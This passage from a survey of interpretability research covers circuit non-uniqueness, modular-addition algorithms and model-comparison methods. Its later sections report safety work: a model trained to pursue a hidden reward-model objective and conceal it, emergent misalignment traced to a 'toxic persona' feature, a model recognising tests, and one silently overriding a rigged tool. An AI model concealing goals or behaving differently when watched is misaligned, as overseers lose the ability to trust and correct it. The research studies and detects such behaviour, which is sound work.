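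To test whether the differences between bands mattered, the team started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those that had appeared in only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas edges that did something specific to rare words would have helped mainly with rare words. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

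The team also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than the edge experiment because the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

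A negative result like this could mean that the tests are insensitive. To check this, the team trained small Transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. In these models, edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying. The smallest units in the circuits were whole heads and MLP layers, so bands could still differ in which features they use inside a component.

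Here ACDC seems to pick one of many interchangeable routes, and small differences in the data determine which. A single run therefore can't identify *the* circuit for a task, and a difference between two circuits doesn't by itself show that a model uses two mechanisms. Running the search several times and keeping the edges that recur takes little compute and helps find the stable part.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

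In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem and should treat its explanations as statistical estimates.

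In its framework, a researcher first declares which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. If $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$ and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the explanation's risk is its average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q(N),\, S_e(q))\big]$$

$D$ measures error. A question might be what the network would output if a certain activation were zero. Faithfulness covers only the questions about ablating the rest of the network, while IIA is one minus the risk over interchange interventions. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest risk. When some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that tie with it, as forcing A and B to 1 did above. If several remain, the paper recommends reporting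 all of them, or at least describing the set, instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

The framework also calls for a comparison with networks that lack the mechanism. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks and none that matches the real score, $\hat p$ is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

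Comparing trained models with randomised ones weakened some results that had seemed clear. Linear probes detected the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but at no layer significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of it. For parts of speech, probes beat the randomised networks only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the input tokens, so finding it there is not evidence that the model computed it.

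Testing a method on randomised networks can show whether it finds explanations even in networks that have learned nothing. This test can't separate two explanations that both fit the trained network and both fail on the random ones, as in most of Méloux and colleagues' examples. Choosing between them requires new interventions or a defensible reason to exclude one.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

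Some researchers doubt that uniqueness matters. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view of neural networks, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what a model does.

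This view came up in a dispute over distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping part of an activation can change a model's answer by switching on a normally dormant pathway, which gives a misleading picture of how the model usually works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation is still useful for prediction and control. Both points can be true, because explaining how a model usually works is a different goal from predicting and controlling what it does.

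*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists that explanations are tools for a chosen purpose, but points out that testing their usefulness also requires a baseline and a measure of uncertainty. Showing that a network implements one true algorithm is harder, because the evidence must rule out the alternatives.

The pragmatic reply works best when the explanations agree on everything a user will ask, as the two formulations of mechanics do. The circuits in the two-pathway example don't, so an engineer who believed that A alone produced a harmful output might delete A and find that the output hadn't changed, because B was still there. Explanations that do equally well on every test so far can also disagree about new inputs, where a safety team would most want to rely on them. Sun and Toneva respond to non-uniqueness by comparing the sets of networks that interpretations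 describe, so they don't have to choose a single explanation first.

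## Whether two models compute in the same way

Modular addition is a simple setting for testing whether networks that give the same answers also compute them the same way. Numbers wrap around after a fixed value *p*, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add with *p* = 59 and found two main algorithms, which they called Clock and Pizza.

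### The clock and pizza algorithms

Both algorithms first place each number *a* on a circle at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ sets the spacing between consecutive numbers.

The clock algorithm then adds the two angles, using the standard trigonometric identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

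The result is the point on the circle for the correct answer. Each possible answer $c$ gets the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the sum. This method has to multiply values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$. Attention can do this because a head multiplies what it reads from one position by a weight that can depend on another position.

The pizza algorithm avoids this multiplication by averaging the two points. Their midpoint lies inside the circle:

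$$m = \cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\,\big(\cos (w(a+b)/2),\ \sin (w(a+b)/2)\big)$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double the angle. It can do so with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$ for every $t$. If $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the coordinates of the midpoint, one version computes

$$\alpha = |m_x| - |m_y|, \qquad \beta = \frac{|m_x + m_y| - |m_x - m_y|}{\sqrt 2}$$

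and gives answer $c$ the logit

$$\alpha \cos wc + \beta \sin wc \;\approx\; |\cos (w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The trained networks used a more complicated version of the same approximation. The extra factor $|\cos (w(a-b)/2)|$ makes the pizza algorithm less confident when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. A 12-hour clock with $k = 1$ shows why:

| Sum | Answer | Clock's point | Pizza's midpoint | Pizza's $(\alpha, \beta)$ |
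|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 4 | 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.87) | (−0.87, 0) |
| 8 + 10 | 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.87) | (−0.87, 0) |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 + 8 | 10 | (0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first two sums have opposite midpoints, and the absolute values give them the same result. In the last two, the inputs are opposite each other, so both midpoints fall at the centre and the algorithm can't separate 8 from 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when *p* is 59, but nearly opposite ones still give a weak signal. The networks compensated by using several circles with different values of $k$. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three. A clock network with three circles got them all right.

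The architecture influenced which algorithm a network learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, while those forced to attend equally to both numbers tended to learn the pizza. Between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock as attention increased, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, so the clock and the pizza were not the only solutions.

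### A dispute over the two algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They model the input to a first-layer neuron as

$$\cos(wa + \phi_1) + \cos(wb + \phi_2)$$

If the two phases $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are equal, a group of neurons with the same $k$ encodes only the midpoint used in the pizza algorithm. The team downloaded a clock network and a pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues. In a group of neurons from each network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc expected from the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks, with or without ordinary attention, also had mostly matching phases. The team concludes that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

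The two kinds of network still differed by a small but statistically significant amount. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from logits and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from the inputs to neurons.

Describing the networks more abstractly can also reconcile the findings, because two networks can share an algorithm at one level of detail and differ at another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both clock and pizza networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one pizza network, for example, a group of neurons with $k = 15$ responds similarly to numbers about four apart, because 59/15 is about 3.9. This narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. Groups with other values of $k$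 pick out other sets, and the correct answer is the candidate that all the sets share. The clock network does the same.

### Circuits and features shared across models

In language models, researchers have mostly compared circuits by hand. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that GPT-2 medium completes indirect-object sentences with the same main steps as GPT-2 small, except that its negative head attends only to the repeated name rather than to all the names, as in GPT-2 small. This head was the most important one for GPT-2 medium's preference for the right name.

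Merullo and colleagues also studied a second task in GPT-2 medium, naming the colour of one of three objects described in the prompt. Of the 32 heads most important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. On the colour task, the heads that should have steered the model away from wrong answers gave a noisy signal. When the researchers made four heads behave as they do on the indirect-object task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in heads, because the later heads responded as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

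*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several tasks through the training of Pythia models. Models of different sizes tended to acquire each ability after about the same number of tokens. According to Sun and Toneva, the Pythia models' indirect-object circuit, which differs from GPT-2's, was consistent across sizes, although larger models used more components for it.

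*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that comparisons between models often rely on how much their circuits overlap. The paper's interchangeable copying circuits show that overlap is a poor guide.

Researchers can also compare features across models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates activations from four language models into a common space and trains a single sparse autoencoder there, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time. When two of the models were given the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 active features, or about 60% of the features active in either model. The overlap was similar for OLMo, which was not used to train the autoencoder. One feature responded to words for nationalities in every model shown. *SharedSAE* (2026) also uses one dictionary for several language models.

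These results are much better than the 8% match between separately trained dictionaries for two embedding models, but the comparison is unfair because the adapters are designed to make the models' activations compatible, which builds in some agreement. Shared features also show only that two models represent similar things. The models may still compute differently, as clock and pizza networks do even though both place numbers on circles.

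### Comparing sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an algorithm, without first working out what that algorithm is. If a large model and a small one shared an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the findings to both. They might also be able to relate a complicated task to a simpler one they already understand.

They call two interpretations equivalent if both have the same implementations, meaning that every network that fits one also fits the other. For example, "average the two points, then double the angle" is equivalent to "add the two points, then double the angle", because the sum is twice the average, so any network that fits one description fits the other. The clock interpretation is not equivalent to either, because it also requires an intermediate point that is always the same distance from the centre.

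Two interpretations that fit the same network may still differ, because other networks may fit only one of them. Comparing the whole sets of networks that fit each interpretation therefore helps determine whether the interpretations are the same.

The interpretations also need a fixed level of detail. Otherwise, one could describe both the clock and the pizza as "add the numbers and wrap around at 59" and call them equivalent. Sun and Toneva prove that if any level is allowed, all models with the same outputs share an interpretation.

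### The Congruity score

Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm, so Sun and Toneva's method, Congruity, samples some of them. If a component doesn't affect how a model performs a task, changing that component should produce a new network with the same interpretation. Each round has three steps:

1. Make two variants of model 1 and two of model 2 by changing unimportant components.
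2. Run the variants on the same inputs and collect their hidden activations.
3. Add a point if model 1's variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of model 2. Then make the same comparison starting from model 2.

After $n$ rounds, the total $s$ lies between 0 and $2n$, and the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models use clearly different algorithms, each variant should be closer to the other variant of its own model. Both comparisons then add a point every time, so $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, each comparison adds a point about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is close to 1.

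Suppose $n = 10$ and $s = 12$, perhaps with seven points from model 1's comparisons and five from model 2's. Then $s/n$ is 1.2 and the score is 0.8. Two identical sets would get about the same score by chance. If all 20 comparisons were independent coin tosses, the average score would be 0.82, because $s$ is rarely exactly 10. A short run therefore can't distinguish a perfect match from a fairly good one.

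The distance between two sets of activations measures how well a linear map can turn one into the other. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the activations from all layers of the two networks, then

$$d_{\text{repr}} = \max\Big(\inf_{\|A\| \le 1} \|A H_1 - H_2\|,\ \inf_{\|B\| \le 1} \|H_1 - B H_2\|\Big)$$

The maps $A$ and $B$ may rotate or shrink the activations but not stretch them. Taking the larger of the two errors requires the translation to work in both directions.

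Identical sets should score near 1, but a score of 1 does not prove that the sets are identical. For example, model 1's variants might be almost the same as one another, while model 2's are scattered around them in different directions. Model 1's variants are then always closest to each other, which earns 10 points in 10 rounds. Each of model 2's variants is closer to model 1's variants than to its own partner, which earns none. The total is 10, so the score is 1 even though the sets differ. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal this.

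### Tests on known algorithms and language models

Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on six algorithms they had written to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first. One of these sorts it in descending order and then adds to each number its position, counting from zero. With three numbers, (3, 2, 1) becomes (3, 3, 3), and the equal results show that the list is valid. The other two look for duplicates. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, so (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1), and the repeated 1 reveals the duplicate.

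For each algorithm, the researchers compiled a Transformer and trained 100 networks to follow the same internal steps. The 600 networks had two to six layers, varied widely in width, and were all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore separated the algorithms and reflected how closely they were related. This is the best evidence for the method because the researchers knew the right answers and had built all the networks in the same way.

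The second experiment compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the indirect-object task. For each model, the researchers made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit that earlier studies had found with the outputs those heads would have produced on a sentence with the two names swapped. Using 200 sentences, they found average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This matches the earlier finding that each family has its own circuit.

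But the models with the same circuit also came from the same family, with similar training data and design, so congruity may reflect the family rather than the algorithm. A better test would use models from one family with different algorithms, or models from different families with the same algorithm. Two pairs also scored higher than expected: Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that the models' name-copying heads may have subtle similarities, but they don't know the reason.

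The third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2. In one, the model labelled a word's part of speech after examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb". In the other, it did ordinary next-word prediction on 100 sentences from the web. The researchers found the attention heads that mattered for labelling, then compared their combined output with the model's activations before different kinds of token.

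| Next token | Congruity with part-of-speech labelling |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.48 |
| Articles, prepositions | Not distinguishable from all tokens |
| Punctuation in general, opening brackets and quotation marks | Higher, small effect |
| Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Higher, medium effect |
| Closing brackets and quotation marks | Higher, medium effect |

Sun and Toneva had expected tokens that depend mainly on grammar to resemble part-of-speech labelling. They put the end of a sentence in this group but argued that articles and prepositions depend more on meaning. That division is debatable, because predicting that an article comes next seems largely grammatical, even if choosing between "a" and "the" may depend on meaning. The score of 0.48 for all tokens is hard to interpret, since both tasks use the same model. The experiment suggests where to look for shared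 mechanisms but does not yet identify one.

### Bounds on the distance between interpretations

Sun and Toneva also try to prove that similar activations indicate equivalent interpretations. They start with a distance $d$ between two implementations, based on the values of their internal variables. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sets of implementations of interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$. The distance between the interpretations is

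$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = \max\Big(\sup_{F \in I_1} \inf_{G \in I_2} d(F, G),\ \sup_{G \in I_2} \inf_{F \in I_1} d(F, G)\Big)$$

In words, find the nearest neighbour in the other set for every implementation, then take the largest of these distances. A second quantity, interpretive compression, is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation:

$$\kappa(A) = \sup_{F, F' \in I} d(F, F')$$

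For example, suppose that the implementations of $A_1$ lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and those of $A_2$ lie at 1 and 5. The point at 5 is 3 away from the nearest implementation of the other interpretation, and every other point is 1 away, so $d_{\text{interp}}$ is 3. The compressions of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are 2 and 4, respectively. Compression is high for a vague interpretation, which fits many different networks, and zero for one that specifies every weight, which fits a single network.

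The upper bound is

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{\text{repr}} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\kappa_1, \kappa_2$ | Compression of each interpretation, measured on the first model's architecture |
| $\omega$ | Error in recovering the relevant circuit variables from the activations |
| $d_{\text{repr}}$ | Linear distance between the two models' activations |
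| $\delta_1, \delta_2$ | Error in translating linearly between each model's layers and its output |
| $\Delta$ | Limit on the difference between the two models' outputs |

Similar activations therefore guarantee similar interpretations only if all the other terms in the bound are also small. When an interpretation is vague, its compression term dominates the bound, and similar activations are only weak evidence of similar interpretations.

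The lower bound is meant to show that very different activations imply different interpretations:

$$d_{\text{interp}} \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1) + 1}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the map from the first model's circuit to its activations, and $\mathrm{Lip}(\rho_1)$ is the largest factor by which this map can magnify a difference between circuits. If a small change in a circuit can greatly change the activations, different activations are weaker evidence of different interpretations.

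A lemma in the paper's appendix proves, under the same assumptions, that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is never greater than $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$. The theory requires every layer to be nearly convertible into the model's output and back, so two models with similar outputs must also have nearly interconvertible activations. The numerator of the bound is therefore never positive, which makes the bound uninformative, since a distance is never negative anyway.

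Suppose each $\kappa$ is 0.5, $\omega$ is 0.05, $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\Delta$ are each 0.1, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is 0.2. The upper bound is 1.6, of which compression contributes 1. The numerator of the lower bound is −0.1, so the bounds allow the interpretations to be identical or quite far apart.

A third result concerns the comparisons that Congruity counts. For any margin $\varepsilon$, a variant might not be closest to its own partner for two reasons: the partners may be further apart than $\kappa_1 + \varepsilon$, or a variant of the other model may be closer than $d_{\text{interp}} - \varepsilon$. If both are rare, the partners should nearly always be closer. This reasoning requires $\kappa_1 + \varepsilon$ to be no larger than $d_{\text{interp}} - \varepsilon$, but the published statement omits that condition. Without it, a very large $\varepsilon$ would imply that partners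 are always closer, even when the two interpretations are identical and the true chance is one half. The case for Congruity therefore rests more on the experiments than on the theory.

### Objections and replies

Measuring congruity doesn't require interpreting the models, but it does require identifying unimportant components. Sun and Toneva argue that this is feasible even though finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable in general, because congruity requires only some components that can be changed individually without affecting behaviour. Attribution patching can find these quickly. But a head that seems unimportant on its own may be a backup for another, and changing several such heads at once could alter the algorithm that the variants are supposed to share.

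Sun and Toneva say that the level of detail Congruity compares depends entirely on the interventions used to make the variants. They suggest defining the set of implementations by those interventions, and note that there is little research on how to choose them. Two teams that chose different interventions could therefore get different scores for the same pair of models without either making a mistake. Sampling may also miss the most unusual implementations, and this error can only make the measured compression too low.

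Another objection is that linear maps may be too simple for harder tasks. Sun and Toneva chose them because of the linear representation hypothesis, and they note that activations could be transformed non-linearly before being compared. They acknowledge that linear comparison may work badly when activations lie on complicated curved surfaces. More flexible maps bring back the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, because a flexible enough map can create the agreement being measured.

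Congruity also compares models only on the inputs that researchers choose. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods miss mechanisms active only on unusual inputs. They propose tensor similarity, which compares weights and needs no data. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparisons on ordinary pictures missed the change, while tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9.

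Tensor similarity requires networks that multiply pairs of linear functions instead of using standard activation functions and softmax attention. Swapping the two functions in each pair changes the weight matrices but not the output or the tensor similarity score. The largest test on language used a two-layer Transformer. Tensor similarity also measures something different from Congruity. Two whole models score 1 exactly when their outputs are the same up to a positive scaling factor, so the score would not distinguish two algorithms that always give the same output.

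Finally, a high Congruity score doesn't identify the shared algorithm. Sun and Toneva agree and leave identifying it for future work. They claim that the score can reduce how much interpretation is needed. For example, they conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are equivalent on the indirect-object task, so interpreting the smaller one should be enough. Someone would still have to interpret that model by hand, and the result would cover only the task and level of detail that the comparison tested.

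## What the methods are used for, and the dispute over their aim

Safety teams already use features, and occasionally circuits, to investigate specific problems, such as a model that misbehaves for no obvious reason. In several of these cases, a simpler tool worked as well or better. This is part of why two leading teams have changed their goals.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other researchers to find it. The objective was to do whatever the model expected would score highly with reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the model's training text included invented documents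 about a supposed Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams had sparse autoencoders, but they could also find the Oxford study by searching the text of the training documents. The result is therefore good evidence for giving auditors access to a model's weights and training data, but much weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful.

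Later tests with AI agents as auditors support the same conclusion. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic found that an agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating text. When they trained an SAE only on general text, it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help the agent.

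Plain search worked very well for agents that could search only the early training data. They often typed in "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and looked mainly there.

### A feature for a toxic persona

A model trained further on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, sometimes starts to behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI team compared the activity of SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training. Several features that had become more active represented types of character, and one, the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in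 the retrained models reduced them. Its activity also helped predict whether a retrained model would be misaligned.

This suggests that the narrow training strengthened a character the model had already learned from text, which would explain why the bad behaviour spread so widely. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore the model's behaviour.

Finding a direction that controls the behaviour doesn't require an SAE either. In the same year, Soligo, Turner and colleagues subtracted an open model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in models retrained on different data. The SAE's advantage was that the passages that activated its feature suggested what the direction meant.

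### Steering a model that recognises tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for this awareness and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

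The 8% is hard to interpret because changing a model's activations could itself cause some bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. Still, relying on the original 0% would have been more misleading.

### Describing activations in sentences

For its 2026 assessments, Anthropic added natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into ordinary text. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

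$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on text summaries written by Claude, and later penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. With the summaries alone, the reconstructor explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs reached 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

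NLAs helped to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In a prompt that mentioned vodka, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before that word appeared. This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

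In another case, a researcher asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The team checked this explanation with an attribution graph, which supported it, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. A simple probe might also have found the early answer, but it would not have shown how the model weighed that answer against the tool's result.

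NLAs also pick up signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never wrote down any suspicion. The figure was 26% for a popular set of programming problems and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if at least one description mentioned testing. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how often the model believes it is in one. On a blackmail test, this method found less awareness than the model expressed in its written reasoning.

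Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model a follow-up question might work as well. They prefer NLAs because a model could answer dishonestly, or notice clues on rereading that it had missed the first time.

Agents found the hidden objective more often with NLAs than with SAEs. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded only 12–15% of the time, but agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The results also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

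### What the descriptions leave out

An NLA does not divide an activation into parts. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique published on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given claim, and that the verbalizer may invent the reasoning that an auditor wants to monitor.

The second worry has some support. On a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several token positions. But the researchers established this for claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself. There is no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning, so the researchers confirm important findings by other methods.

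NLAs are also expensive, since they write hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' outputs into words, takes much less compute to run. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, which here describe how small changes to the residual stream at one layer would affect what the model computes later. Averaging these slopes over many positions in many texts gives one linear map per layer, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens therefore includes an estimate of what the remaining layers do.

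A few extreme values can distort an average. If one slope is 1 at nine positions and −20 at a tenth, the average is −1.1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

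Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts the lens finds form a "global workspace", a term from theories of human consciousness. A model can report these concepts, use them as steps in reasoning it doesn't write out, and pass them to many other computations. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, adds that this doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

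The lens shows which concepts are available at a layer, but not which heads or neurons put them there. Because it uses the same map for every text, it also misses cases where the context changes what an activation does.

### Google DeepMind's case for narrower goals

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of future AI, and to test its progress on current models.

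Some of Google DeepMind's reasons were about the methods. It was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Dictionary learning still had large errors that showed no sign of going away, self-repair made ablations hard to interpret, and models designed to be interpretable were too expensive to compete with leading ones. Models had also become harder to study, because much of their important behaviour now involved long reasoning, tools and many turns of conversation, and a circuit for predicting one token covers very little of that.

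Other reasons were more hopeful. Models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks and recognising when they were being tested, and researchers had become better at training models with known flaws to practise on. The team had also found that partial understanding was often useful.

The team's best argument comes from its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, but later realised that it couldn't say what anyone could do with an error that was lower but still well above zero. Practical tests were more informative, such as those of SAE probes, which gave disappointing results. The team cut back its SAE research, though it still considers SAEs useful for discovery.

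The researchers now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, and trying the simplest methods first. They admit that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching thoughts like "I should lie now", but miss more careful deception.

### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on weight-sparse models, replied within days with a personal view, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that understanding a model matters most when its behaviour can't settle the question, for instance when a model that is scheming and one that isn't would give the same answers. Gao also argues that if developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and future systems may differ greatly from the ones they tested it on.

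In the Sonnet 4.5 case, steering changed the model's behaviour, but the change alone did not show whether the model would behave that way outside a test.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace activations with ones simulated from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. As an example of progress, Gao notes that circuits in weight-sparse models are much smaller than the indirect-object circuit, though the comparison favors the weight-sparse models because they were built to be easy to interpret. Gao expects that the technique can be extended to existing models, and hopes that fully understanding GPT-1 would show researchers how to tackle GPT-2.

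Commenters on Gao's post disagreed about the goal. One doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, because a model contains far more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. This commenter also asked why the goal should be called ambitious if it shrinks to explanations that are merely more reliable. Another defended the larger goal, arguing that any partial signal loses value once developers optimise against it, because training then favours models that hide whatever the signal detects. A deeper understanding might help developers correct the underlying cause instead.

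The main disagreement is about what should count as success. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, as it would any other method. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this biases the outcome, because interpretability methods take extra effort and have to compete with simple methods that don't. The work that survives would then be whatever improves a score, whether or not anyone understands more. Google DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding, such as searching for a hidden objective or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

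That answer works for questions people already know how to ask. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that major discoveries seldom start that way, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. A reply pointed out that most progress comes from small improvements. Neither argument helps much in deciding how to divide researchers between the two approaches. Google DeepMind calls reverse engineering "one bet among several" and argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere, not that ambitious work should stop.

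### Anthropic's new priorities

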